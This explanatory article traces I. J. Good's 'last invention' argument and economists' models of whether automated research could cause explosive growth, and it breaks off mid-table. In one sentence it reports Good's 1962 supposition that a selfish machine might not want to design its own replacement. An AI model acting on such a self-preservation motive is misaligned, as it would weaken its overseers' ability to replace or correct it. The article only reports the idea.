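# Whether AI could be the last invention humans need to make

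## Where the claim comes from and what it says

The idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could be the last invention humans need to make comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would also outdo them at designing machines, and from then on people could leave inventing to it. Philosophers took this up as an argument about intelligence. Economists applied it to growth, because new ideas account for much of the long-run rise in living standards, and a machine that produced ideas could change how fast they arrive. People now use "last invention" to mean several different claims, which causes a good part of the disagreement about it.

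### Good's argument

Good developed the argument over several years. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, that an "explosion" would clearly follow, and that machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. They would then educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. A footnote defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", so the word described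 the speed of science and did not refer directly to economic output.

The version that people quote is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. According to the paper's dating note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, it grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963, and Good finished the text in May 1964. It appeared in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*. The volume carries a 1965 copyright, though some bibliographies list the same paper as Good (1966). The argument runs as follows:

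1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So people could stop inventing once they had built one. It would be "the last invention that man need ever make", on condition that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

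Good's definition in step 1 requires superiority in every intellectual activity, so a machine that proves theorems better than any mathematician but chooses experiments badly does not qualify. Once a machine meets that standard, steps 2 and 3 are hard to dispute, but step 4 needs more support than Good gave it.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers filled in some of what is missing there. He started from a machine more intelligent than any person. Such a machine is better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that people can design. If people designed the first machine, then that machine can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. If each machine does so, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines. Chalmers called whatever might prevent this a "defeater",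 and listed disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Good had already considered disinclination in 1962, when he wrote that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

But each machine can be better than the last without causing an explosion. If the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third is 5 per cent better than the second, and the gains keep halving, every machine improves on its predecessor but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. The gains could also stay the same size but each take longer to find than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some scarce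 input slows the process.

Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for in 1985 and 1996 respectively. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the chips. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. These intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would happen in that time. Economists use "singularity" only for cases like this, in which a quantity in a model becomes infinite at a finite date, while Chalmers used it more loosely, for the intelligence explosion itself. He accepted that physics rules out a literal infinity, but thought human brains were unlikely to be anywhere near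 the physical limits.

Good was less certain than the word "unquestionably" suggests. In the 1962 essay, Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that there was none. An editor's note at the end added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. Much of what economists have since written on the subject makes a similar point.

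Writers often leave out the condition in step 5. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes Good's whole sentence. Chalmers ends the quotation at "ever make", as does the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Good himself did not mention control in another sentence, reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth, which gives better than even odds that people will build the machine within the twentieth century and that it will be the last invention they need make. The omission matters because people who could not control the machine would still have something left to invent. But Good did not mean the condition as a reason to hold back. His 1965 paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

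### Inventions that lead to other inventions

Most inventions raise productivity growth only while firms and households are adopting them. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues contrast these inventions with two types whose effects last much longer.

A general purpose technology spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, cite as examples the microprocessor and the electric motor, which changed manufacturing, farming, shops and house building. Such technologies have long-lasting effects because improvements and new uses reinforce each other. Better microprocessors make new products worth developing, those products increase demand for microprocessors, and that demand pays for the next improvement.

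An "invention of a method of invention" is an invention that makes research more productive. The phrase comes from the economist Zvi Griliches, who used it in 1957 to describe hybrid corn. Plant breeders had concentrated on self-fertilisation, which produced increasingly specialised natural varieties. Double-cross hybridisation gave them a way to breed many new varieties, each suited to its own locality, and it worked for other crops too. Optical lenses are an older example. They were useful in spectacles, but they also opened up whole fields of study, because microscopes and telescopes let scientists see things nobody had seen before.

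An invention can belong to one type but not the other. Cockburn and colleagues mention the OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for laboratory work. It changed how biomedical researchers do experiments, but it has no obvious use in aircraft design. Digital computing belongs to both types, and Baily and colleagues see suggestive evidence that generative AI does too.

Good's machine would be an extreme example of an invention of a method of invention. A microscope makes a biologist more productive, but the biologist still has to decide what to look at and work out what it means. An ultraintelligent machine would do that work too, which is why Good could call it the last invention.

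### Three claims in one phrase

When people say that AI could be the last invention, they may mean any of the following:

- No later invention need come from people.
- No later general purpose technology will be made by people.
- Economic growth will explode.

Good's 1965 sentence is only about what humans need to invent. Later writers added the claim about economic growth, and they use "explode" in two senses. Forecasters usually mean growth about ten times recent rates, or roughly 30 per cent a year. In economists' models, "explode" means that the growth rate keeps rising.

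People could stop needing to invent without any explosion in growth. If machines matched the best scientists and engineers at everything they do, and every laboratory replaced its staff with them one for one, nobody would need to invent anything again. But if chips and electricity were so expensive that laboratories added machines only as fast as they used to add staff, ideas would arrive and the economy would grow at the old pace. For growth to explode, research effort would have to rise much faster than before, or each unit of effort would have to yield much more. The results would also have to reach farms, factories and hospitals without a long diffusion lag, the delay between an invention and its widespread productive use.

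Cunningham and colleagues build a similar distinction into their definitions. Research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in people, chips or other outside inputs. They also point out that firms may keep employing human researchers after machines can do the work, because new tools spread slowly or regulations limit their use. So people might make another general purpose technology long after they had any need to, and Good would still have been right, because his claim was about what people need to make.

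The claim about general purpose technologies is that AI could be the last one people make, though machines could still make more. If machines worked out how to build cheap fusion reactors, and cheap power then spread through every industry and prompted new products, fusion would be a general purpose technology made by machines.

### How economists model the production of ideas

To say when growth would explode and when it would not, economists use an idea production function. It relates the rate of new ideas to research effort and existing knowledge:

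dA/dt = q R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology. For a whole economy, economists usually measure it by total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined quantity of capital and labour. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same equation to AI, with A standing for the efficiency of the algorithms. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising. R is research effort, for instance the number of researchers, and q is a constant that sets the scale. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g:

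g = q R^λ A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort speeds up discovery at a given moment. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers find ideas twice as fast. If λ = 0.5, they find them only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because many of them duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns to research, or how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge grows. If β = 0, a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate for ever. If β = 1, the same researchers produce half the growth rate once technology has doubled. If β is negative, each idea makes the next easier to find, so growth would get faster and faster until it exploded, even with a fixed number of human researchers doing all the inventing.

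Steady growth means that g stays constant. The equation then requires R^λ A^(−β) to stay constant, so the rise in R^λ has to offset the fall in A^(−β) exactly. If research effort grows at rate n, R^λ grows at λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at βg. Setting the two equal gives λn = βg, and so

g = (λ/β) n = r n

The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by one per cent.

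If β = 3.1, an economists' estimate for the US economy as a whole, and λ = 1, then r = 1/3.1, or about 0.32. When research effort grows 1 per cent a year, technology grows about 0.32 per cent a year and takes some 215 years to double. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that research effort grew by an average of 4.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2015. At that pace, the formula gives steady technology growth of about 1.4 per cent a year.

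If research effort stops growing, the growth rate of technology falls toward zero. Technology still improves, but with β = 3.1 each doubling takes about 8.6 times as long as the one before. If the first took 50 years, the second would take about 430. Economists call growth semi-endogenous when it comes from research but stays steady only while research effort keeps growing.

The machines in the earlier example changed nothing, because their number grew only as fast as the human staff had. The result is different if better technology itself adds to research effort. Suppose that R rises in proportion to A, because each improvement in algorithms lets laboratories run proportionally more machine researchers on the same chips. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than one, growth speeds up as technology advances, and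 in the bare equation A becomes infinite at a finite date. If r equals one, growth is steady. If r is below one, growth slows down even though machines do all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expresses the same test in doublings. Progress accelerates when one doubling of cumulative research effort yields more than one doubling of the supply of automated research labour, because the next doubling of effort then takes less time.

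With the economy-wide figure of r = 0.32, the loop fails this test by a wide margin. But returns may be higher in particular fields, and AI research is the field that matters most for an intelligence explosion (a large, rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research).

So far R has been a single quantity, but research consists of many tasks, and so does the rest of the economy. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input or task can stand in for another. It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. In a sandwich shop, σ between butter and margarine is high, because the cook switches to margarine if butter gets expensive. It is close to zero between bread and cheese, because ten times the usual bread with no extra cheese produces hardly any more cheese sandwiches.

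When σ is below one, every task is essential, and no amount of one can make up for the lack of another. A task that improves slowly is then a weak link, which limits total output however fast the other tasks improve. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, growth slows if machines multiply but do not learn to do the remaining human tasks, because people become the limiting factor. Good's definition excludes intellectual weak links, since the machine beats people at all intellectual work, but not physical ones. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years still has to follow its patients for five years, whoever designed the drug.

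## The case that machines can take over invention

New ideas raise output, and higher output pays for more factories, laboratories and computers, but it does not produce more people to come up with the next idea. For this reason, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) treats labour as the limit on growth today.

The case that machines could take over invention and transform growth rests on a feedback loop. Machines are capital, so a richer economy can build more of them. If they could do what researchers do, more machines would find more ideas, which would make the economy richer still. For this loop to transform growth, machines would also have to multiply faster than new ideas get harder to find, and economists disagree mostly about whether they would.

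### Clancy's model

The economist Matt Clancy explains the loop without equations in *What if we could automate invention?*, an article in New Things Under the Sun, his newsletter on innovation research. He measures technology on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. Each step of 0.1 means ten times as much energy, and humanity stands at about 0.7. Clancy assumes that everyone in the world is an inventor, that the population doubles every century, and that each step takes twice as many inventor-years as the one before. He calls these assumptions simple and unrealistic.

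With human inventors, progress is steady. Each step is twice as hard as the last, but the population doubles every century, so each step takes a century. If the population doubled every 50 years, each step would take 50 years. If it stopped growing, each step would take twice as long as the last.

If robots do all the inventing, and the number of robots the economy can build rises tenfold with each step, as its energy use does, then each step has ten times as many inventors as the one before. It needs twice the work, so it takes a fifth as long. The table gives work and inventors as multiples of their level at the first step.

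| Step | Work needed | Human inventors | Years with humans | Robot inventors | Years with robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 8 | 8 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 to 1.1 | 16 | 16 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.16 |

The time the robots need for each step shrinks so quickly that all the steps after 0.7, however many there are, take 25 years in total, which is a singularity. Clancy points out that physics would prevent this, because a civilisation at 3.0 uses the energy of a whole galaxy, and nothing can cross a galaxy in the few months that the arithmetic allows.

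Growth would still explode if the number of robots rose fourfold with each step instead of tenfold, because each step would take half as long as the last. But if the number rose by less than a factor of two, growth would slow down, even with robots doing all the work. With a factor of 1.5, for example, the steps would take 100 years, then 133, then 178.

Clancy chose these numbers to make the mechanism clear, and they favor acceleration. On the economy-wide estimate of β = 3.1, the number of robots would have to grow by a factor of more than 8.6 with each doubling of technology for progress to accelerate. Energy use and total factor productivity are different measures, so Clancy's factors do not apply directly to the real economy. His model shows that the loop can explode, but whether it would depends on the actual returns to research.

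### Automating some research tasks, and then all of them

In Clancy's first model, either people or robots do all the inventing. Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter, models the more realistic case in which machines take over research bit by bit. It divides research into many tasks, such as searching the literature, running experiments and analysing data, and lets machines do some of them.

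They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one, so that every task is essential. They do this because if σ were above one, researchers would not be a necessary input, and ordinary accumulation of machines would be enough to produce a singularity without further automation.

If machines take over half the tasks and then no more, researchers can put twice as many people on each remaining task, so ideas arrive faster for a while. But every later idea still depends on people doing their half, and ideas keep getting harder to find, so the growth rate gradually returns to where it was. The economy ends up richer than it would have been, but it does not grow any faster in the long run.

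Growth stays higher if machines keep taking over new tasks. Clancy works through an example in which they take over 2.3 per cent of the remaining research tasks every year. After a century, people do only 10 per cent of the tasks they did at the start. People whose tasks are automated move to the remaining ones, which adds 2.3 per cent a year to the workforce on each. Population growth adds another 0.7 per cent, so the workforce on each task grows 3 per cent a year and doubles in about 23 years. Since each step needs twice as much work as the one before, the economy advances a step every 23 years instead of every 100.

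Growth never gets faster than that, though. The pace is the same whether machines do 1 per cent of research or 99 per cent, because the people doing the remaining tasks always set it. It depends on how quickly machines take over tasks. The economy could even keep growing with a constant population, at about one step every 30 years.

With λ = 1, the general result that Aghion and colleagues derive is

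g = (n + θ/(1 − σ)) / β

Here n is the growth rate of the number of researchers and θ (theta) is the fraction of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Without automation, θ is zero and the formula reduces to the one for semi-endogenous growth, g = n/β. When σ is close to zero, automation adds θ to the growth of research effort, as in Clancy's example. When σ is 0.5, it adds 2θ, because people crowd into fewer tasks and those tasks also weigh less in the total.

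The result is completely different once machines do every task. Research effort then consists only of machines, whose number rises with output, and output rises with technology. With λ = 1, growth then speeds up if β is below one, and Aghion and colleagues' simplest equation gives the time until the singularity as

t* = 1 / ((1 − β) g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate of technology when machines take over. If technology is growing 2 per cent a year at that point and β = 0.5, the singularity comes after 100 years. If β = 0.9, it comes after 500. So even in a model with a singularity, fully automated research could go on for centuries before reaching it.

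With β = 3.1 there would be no singularity. Aghion and colleagues list this kind of problem among the objections to their own examples. Ideas may be getting harder to find partly because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, and a machine that can absorb far more knowledge could avoid that problem. But if good ideas are running out, a better researcher would not change how many are left to find.

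Machines do not have to do everything to cause a singularity if σ equals one. In that case no task is a strict bottleneck, because enough of one can always make up for a shortage of another. The condition is then

f / ((1 − α) β) > 1

where f is the share of research tasks that machines do and α is capital's share of output, currently about a third. If β were 0.5, machines would need to do just over a third of research tasks. If β were 1, they would need to do two thirds. With β = 3.1 even complete automation of research would fall well short, unless machines also took over much of goods production and so raised α.

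The published proof of this result contains an error. In an annotated copy of the chapter, Charles Jones credits Philip Trammell with finding it and supplying a correct proof. Jones adds that OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro has produced an elegant proof.

Aghion and colleagues also examine Good's scenario, in which intelligence explodes first and the rest of the economy follows. They separate cognitive tasks from physical ones and let a machine improve its own cognitive abilities until they become infinite. If physical tasks are essential, this does little to raise output directly, because the physical work still has to be done. Output explodes only if the superintelligent machine can also invent ways to make physical work much more productive.

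### Automating goods, research or both

Growth can also accelerate while people still do all the research. Suppose machines can do all the work of producing goods, including building more machines. Trammell and Korinek show that output would then grow as fast as the machines could copy themselves, because a shortage of labour would no longer limit production. If people kept improving the machines at a steady pace, the growth rate would keep rising.

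Natural resources would limit growth, but perhaps not by much. The owners of land and other natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income today. If that share stayed at 5 per cent and machines did everything else, output would grow 20 times as fast as technology, compared with 1.5 times now. With technology improving 1 per cent a year, automating production would raise growth from about 1.5 per cent a year to about 20 per cent. Growth could come close to the forecasters' 30 per cent even if people still made every invention.

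Automating research alone has a smaller long-run effect in Trammell and Korinek's main case. They take r to be about a third, so growth would still slow if the population stayed constant. With a growing population, automated research raises long-run technology growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows 1 per cent a year, technology growth rises from about 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year.

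This also limits gradual automation. Aghion and colleagues' formula holds only while machines are plentiful relative to the people doing the remaining tasks. When r is a third, that condition fails unless machines take over tasks very slowly. Once it fails, the number of machines determines the pace, and automating tasks faster no longer helps. Clancy's robots avoid this limit because they multiply easily.

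But the transition could be dramatic even if the long-run effect were small. Trammell and Korinek start from an estimate that the human brain does about 10¹⁵ computations a second. If software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity had been doubling about every ten months, so research effort could grow very quickly until a shortage of people to build chips slowed it. The virtual researchers could also work on automating the production of goods, which might make an otherwise temporary burst of growth permanent.

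They also give reasons why r might be higher for machines than for people:

- Extra resources for human research have to take the form of separate people, who communicate slowly. Extra resources for machine research can go into a single larger system.
- As more people go into research, their average ability falls. Laboratories can avoid this by copying their best model. With this effect removed, one estimate of r is about 0.6.
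- Machine researchers run on chips and software, and research has historically paid off far better in those fields than in the economy as a whole.

However, an invention brings in profits only until a better one replaces it. If machines sped up invention too much, firms might earn too little from each one to cover its cost. Aghion and colleagues model innovation as two steps, the second of which only people can do. In their model, automating the first step can lower growth because it shortens the time in which firms can profit from the second.

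If machines do all the work in both goods production and research, the two loops reinforce each other, and growth becomes explosive for almost any value of r. The main exception is an economy in which natural resources eventually become a strict limit. Trammell and Korinek's results are:

| What machines take over | Long-run growth |
|---|---|
| Goods production, with technology improving steadily | The growth rate keeps rising, or settles at a much higher level if production needs land |
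| Research, r below one | Somewhat faster, and still tied to population growth |
| Research, r above one | Singularity |
| Research, when only so much of it can go on at once | Faster but steady |
| Both | Singularity, unless natural resources become a strict limit |

In the idea production function, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. Trammell, now head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, considers this implausible (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). A robot factory cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because someone has to think of improvements, install them and test them, often in several rounds. Two teams working side by side may also produce the same idea, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

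Trammell therefore adds another input, the technology for dividing research into useful parallel pieces and combining the results. Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project, are an example. If this technology improves as fast as the number of machine researchers grows, the standard results hold. If it improves more slowly than that, though still faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate.

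Researchers have hardly begun to test which of these is right. Trammell still thinks a technological explosion is likely. He expects machines to be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs. His argument is mainly a reason to distrust predictions of when an explosion would happen.

### How much automation would be enough

So far research has been one activity with one value of r. In reality it pays off much better in some fields than others, and the fields affect each other. Better chips make software researchers more productive, for example, and better software lets the same chips run more AI workers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put these links into a growth model. Their condition for explosive growth is

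fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of workers' tasks that AI has taken over in one part of the economy: fY in the production of goods and services, fS in software research, fH in research on computer hardware, and fA in all other research. Each β measures how quickly one kind of research gets harder, and α is again capital's share of output.

The terms come from asking how much additional AI labour a 1 per cent increase in the economy's AI labour eventually leads to. The amount of AI labour depends on how efficient the software is, how good the chips are and how much firms spend on them.

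- In software research, 1 per cent more AI labour raises effort by fS per cent, because AI does only that share of the tasks. Since 1/βS is the returns to research effort when λ = 1, software eventually becomes fS/βS per cent more efficient. Firms can then run that much more AI labour on the same chips.
- In hardware research, the same reasoning gives chips that are fH/βH per cent better.
- In the production of goods and services, output eventually rises by fY per cent. If firms spend a constant share of output on chips, spending on chips rises by fY per cent too.
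- In other research, technology rises by fA/βA per cent. Output rises by more than that, because firms invest some of the extra output in buildings and equipment, which raise output again. This is why the last term also has 1 − α underneath.

If the four effects add up to more than 1 per cent, the extra AI labour more than replaces itself, and growth keeps speeding up.

Davidson and colleagues take βS = 1, βH = 0.2 and βA = 3.1. Hardware research has the lowest value because chips have improved enormously compared with the growth in research effort behind them. With α at about a third, complete automation would make the terms 1 for goods, 1 for software research, 5 for hardware research and 0.48 for other research, a total of about 7.5. Dividing one by that total gives the share of tasks that AI would have to take over everywhere, about 13 per cent. The other thresholds follow in the same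 way:

| Where AI takes over tasks | Share of tasks at the threshold |
|---|---|
| All four parts of the economy | 13 per cent |
| Software and hardware research | 17 per cent |
| Hardware research only | 20 per cent |
| Goods production and other research | 67 per cent |
| Software research only | 100 per cent |
| Other research only | Out of reach |

Hardware matters most by far. Automating a given share of hardware research counts five times as much as automating the same share of goods production. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a later column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the ratio at about ten, but the condition gives five when βH = 0.2. Software research alone only just reaches the threshold when AI does all of it, so a software explosion depends on whether βS is a little above or a little below one, and estimates differ. Other research alone never reaches the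 threshold, which is consistent with Trammell and Korinek's result for r of about a third.

Growth rises well before the threshold. If the terms add up to 0.5, 1 per cent more AI labour leads to another 0.5 per cent, which leads to another 0.25 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2 per cent. If they add up to 0.9, the total is 10 per cent. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 per cent of tasks would double the economy's steady growth rate, and that automating another 5 percentage points would make growth explosive.

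The four economists also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in every other sector, with numbers chosen to match recent trends in AI progress. With those shares the terms add up to about 1.3, well over the threshold, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years. The column, which dates from after mid-July 2026, keeps the figures of 13 per cent, 8 per cent and six years. It adds that an economy close to the threshold could take many decades to reach a singularity, and calls the six-year result an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation. One of the four economists, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did the research at the University of Virginia.

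### What the low thresholds depend on

All of these figures depend on σ being equal to one, which is the most important assumption in the model. Suppose that AI does tasks that make up 13 per cent of costs, and the amount of AI labour rises tenfold. If σ = 1, output rises by about 35 per cent and keeps rising without limit as AI labour grows. If σ = 0.5, output can never rise by more than about 15 per cent, however much AI labour there is, because the tasks that people do limit it. In that case, a loop in which AI labour has to replace itself would fade as AI labour became abundant.

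Davidson and colleagues took the assumption from a 1998 model of automation by the economist Joseph Zeira. Aghion and colleagues had rejected Zeira's version for the production of goods because it implies that growth and capital's share of income should both rise as automation spreads. In the United States, both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century while machines took over one task after another. New Things Under the Sun makes a similar point about research. Word processors, statistical software and search engines have taken over work researchers used to do by hand, but growth has stayed steady or slowed. If σ were one, growth should have risen as a larger share of tasks was automated.

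This is good evidence against taking the 13 per cent figure literally. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter, but show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. They present their results as possibilities. The ranking of sectors depends less on σ because it comes from the large differences in β.

Cunningham and colleagues, who build on the same model, estimate how strong the loop is now within AI research. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI compiles. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate, from AI engineers' reports of how much AI tools speed up their work, that the figure has been about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents. It has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will pass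 15 per cent soon. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

They also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. An AI system could become much better at optimising AI algorithms, where it can quickly test whether a change helped, without becoming much better at the wider range of work the economy needs. Machines could then take over the invention of better AI while people still did much of the inventing in medicine, farming or construction.

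## The case for explosive growth, and the forecasts behind it

Since 1900 the world economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year, so it doubles every 20 to 30 years. At 30 per cent a year it would double about every two years and eight months. Some forecasters think AI could bring such growth this century. Their main argument is that labour is the one major input an economy cannot produce more of by investing, and that AI would change this.

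In 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), examined whether economics gives any reason to rule out explosive growth. His plain-language summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021), uses two past changes to illustrate the speed. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify, and at ten times the pace they would have taken seven years. The world took 38 years to get from the first commercial mobile phone, which cost about $10,000 and gave 30 minutes of talk, to 3.5 billion smartphone users. At ten times the pace, that would have taken about four years. The tenfold pace is an average, and some fields, such as fundamental physics, might move no faster than now.

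### Growth has sped up before

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) starts from two growth records that suggest different futures. Income per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years and shows no sign of accelerating. But the growth of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, has accelerated over ten thousand years. Its annual rate passed 0.03 per cent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took some 6,400 years and the second about 500, so a naive extrapolation suggests the rate could reach 30 per cent within decades.

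Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to this record, and the curve reaches infinite output in 2047. Davidson did not take the date literally, because the same curve implies that growth should already be about 7 per cent. Starting from the actual growth rate of about 3.5 per cent delayed explosive growth by about 40 years.

The extrapolation is weak evidence without an explanation of the acceleration, which Davidson attributes to population growth. For most of history a better farming method fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880 people in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. New ideas then made people richer but no longer increased the population, and growth soon stopped accelerating. Economists call an input accumulable if an economy can get more of it by investing its output. Machines are accumulable and workers no longer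 are, but AI that could do any job would make labour accumulable again.

The historical evidence for this theory is suggestive. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had no contact with one another after about 10,000 BCE. By 1500 their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their starting populations, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening at random. However, estimates of ancient output are very rough, and growth may have been flat from 5000 BCE until 1500. In that case the Industrial Revolution looks more like a single break, perhaps caused by a switch to production that needed less land, and there is less reason to expect AI to repeat it.

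Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 per cent. He combined a chance of more than 30 per cent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of more than a third that growth then explodes. These are lower bounds, and elsewhere in his report he gives his overall estimate as about 30 per cent. He also gave at least a 25 per cent chance that by 2100 the world economy would be doubling only every 50 years or so. Both forecasts come from the same theory, in which economic growth depends on the number of researchers. If population growth slows, economic growth slows too, unless machines also do research.

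### Why machines that do every job change the arithmetic

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu, who both worked at Epoch AI, tried to quantify the argument for explosive growth and the objections to it. They counted a year as explosive only if world output rose at least 30 per cent above its previous peak, so that a rebound from a disaster would not qualify.

If machines can do every job and an economy can copy every factory and office, doubling its machines and equipment doubles its output. Some of the new machines also do research, and everyone can use a new idea at the same time, so output rises further. With returns to research effort of r = 0.32, the economy-wide estimate, doubling research effort eventually raises technology by about 25 per cent. Doubling inputs then raises output to about 2.5 times its previous level, which leaves proportionally more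 to invest in the next round, so growth keeps speeding up.

Copying may work less well than this, for instance if good sites run out. Let d be the percentage by which output rises when all machines and equipment increase by 1 per cent and technology stays the same. Growth accelerates if

d + r > 1

so with r = 0.32, d can be as low as 0.68. Estimates for present-day economies are well above that. This is how a value of r that is far too low for research to run away by itself can still be high enough when machines do everything else as well.

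### Explosive growth without new inventions

Erdil and Besiroglu's next argument does not need research at all. They took a standard growth model, held technology constant, and let the economy invest in AI workers as well as ordinary equipment. Growth then settles at 30 per cent a year or more if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of an AI that does the work of one person and s is the share of output that the economy invests. If software were as efficient as a human brain running at 10¹⁵ computations a second, c would have been about $15,000 at 2023 prices. An economy would then have to invest about a fifth of its output, which is normal for Western countries and low by East Asian standards.

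Like Trammell and Korinek's result for goods production, this means that the case for explosive growth does not depend on the case for an intelligence explosion.

But the result is very sensitive to cost. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁶ computations a second, which is also a plausible estimate, c rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Chip prices halve about every two and a half years, which would help. The cost of robots is a more serious problem, and the calculation leaves it out. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an advanced industrial system for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one at that price, then by the formula the economy would have to invest more than 80 per cent of its output. Many jobs need no robot, and mass production would make robots cheaper, but the claim that ordinary automation is enough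 depends on how cheap they get.

When a population doubles, it can consume twice as much of the same things. AI workers would instead have to raise the consumption of the people who already exist, who may not want ten times as much of what they have now. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that output would rise enormously if everyone lived as the wealthiest people in their own country do, and that this needs no new technology. They concede that explosive growth would be much harder to reach if AI did little to speed up research.

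Their remaining argument is about a one-off jump. Suppose people still do a share f of all tasks, AI makes the rest so cheap that they stop limiting production, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If people keep a tenth of the tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. If that happens within about 17 years, growth averages 30 per cent a year. Over 50 years it averages less than 10 per cent. If people keep a quarter of the tasks and σ is a third, output rises only eightfold, which is explosive if it takes eight years and unremarkable if it takes forty.

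Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument least. Nobody knows f, and the formula assumes practically unlimited AI work on every automated task. If AI added only nine times as much work to each task as people do now, output could rise tenfold at most, even if every task were automated. Their range for σ, 0.45 to 0.87, comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the US economy, which is only a stand-in for how easily one task replaces another.

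### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu then judged how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth, assuming AI that can broadly replace human workers.

| Objection | Their reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation will hold AI back | Restrictions would have to last for decades almost everywhere, while AI gets cheaper to train | Unlikely |
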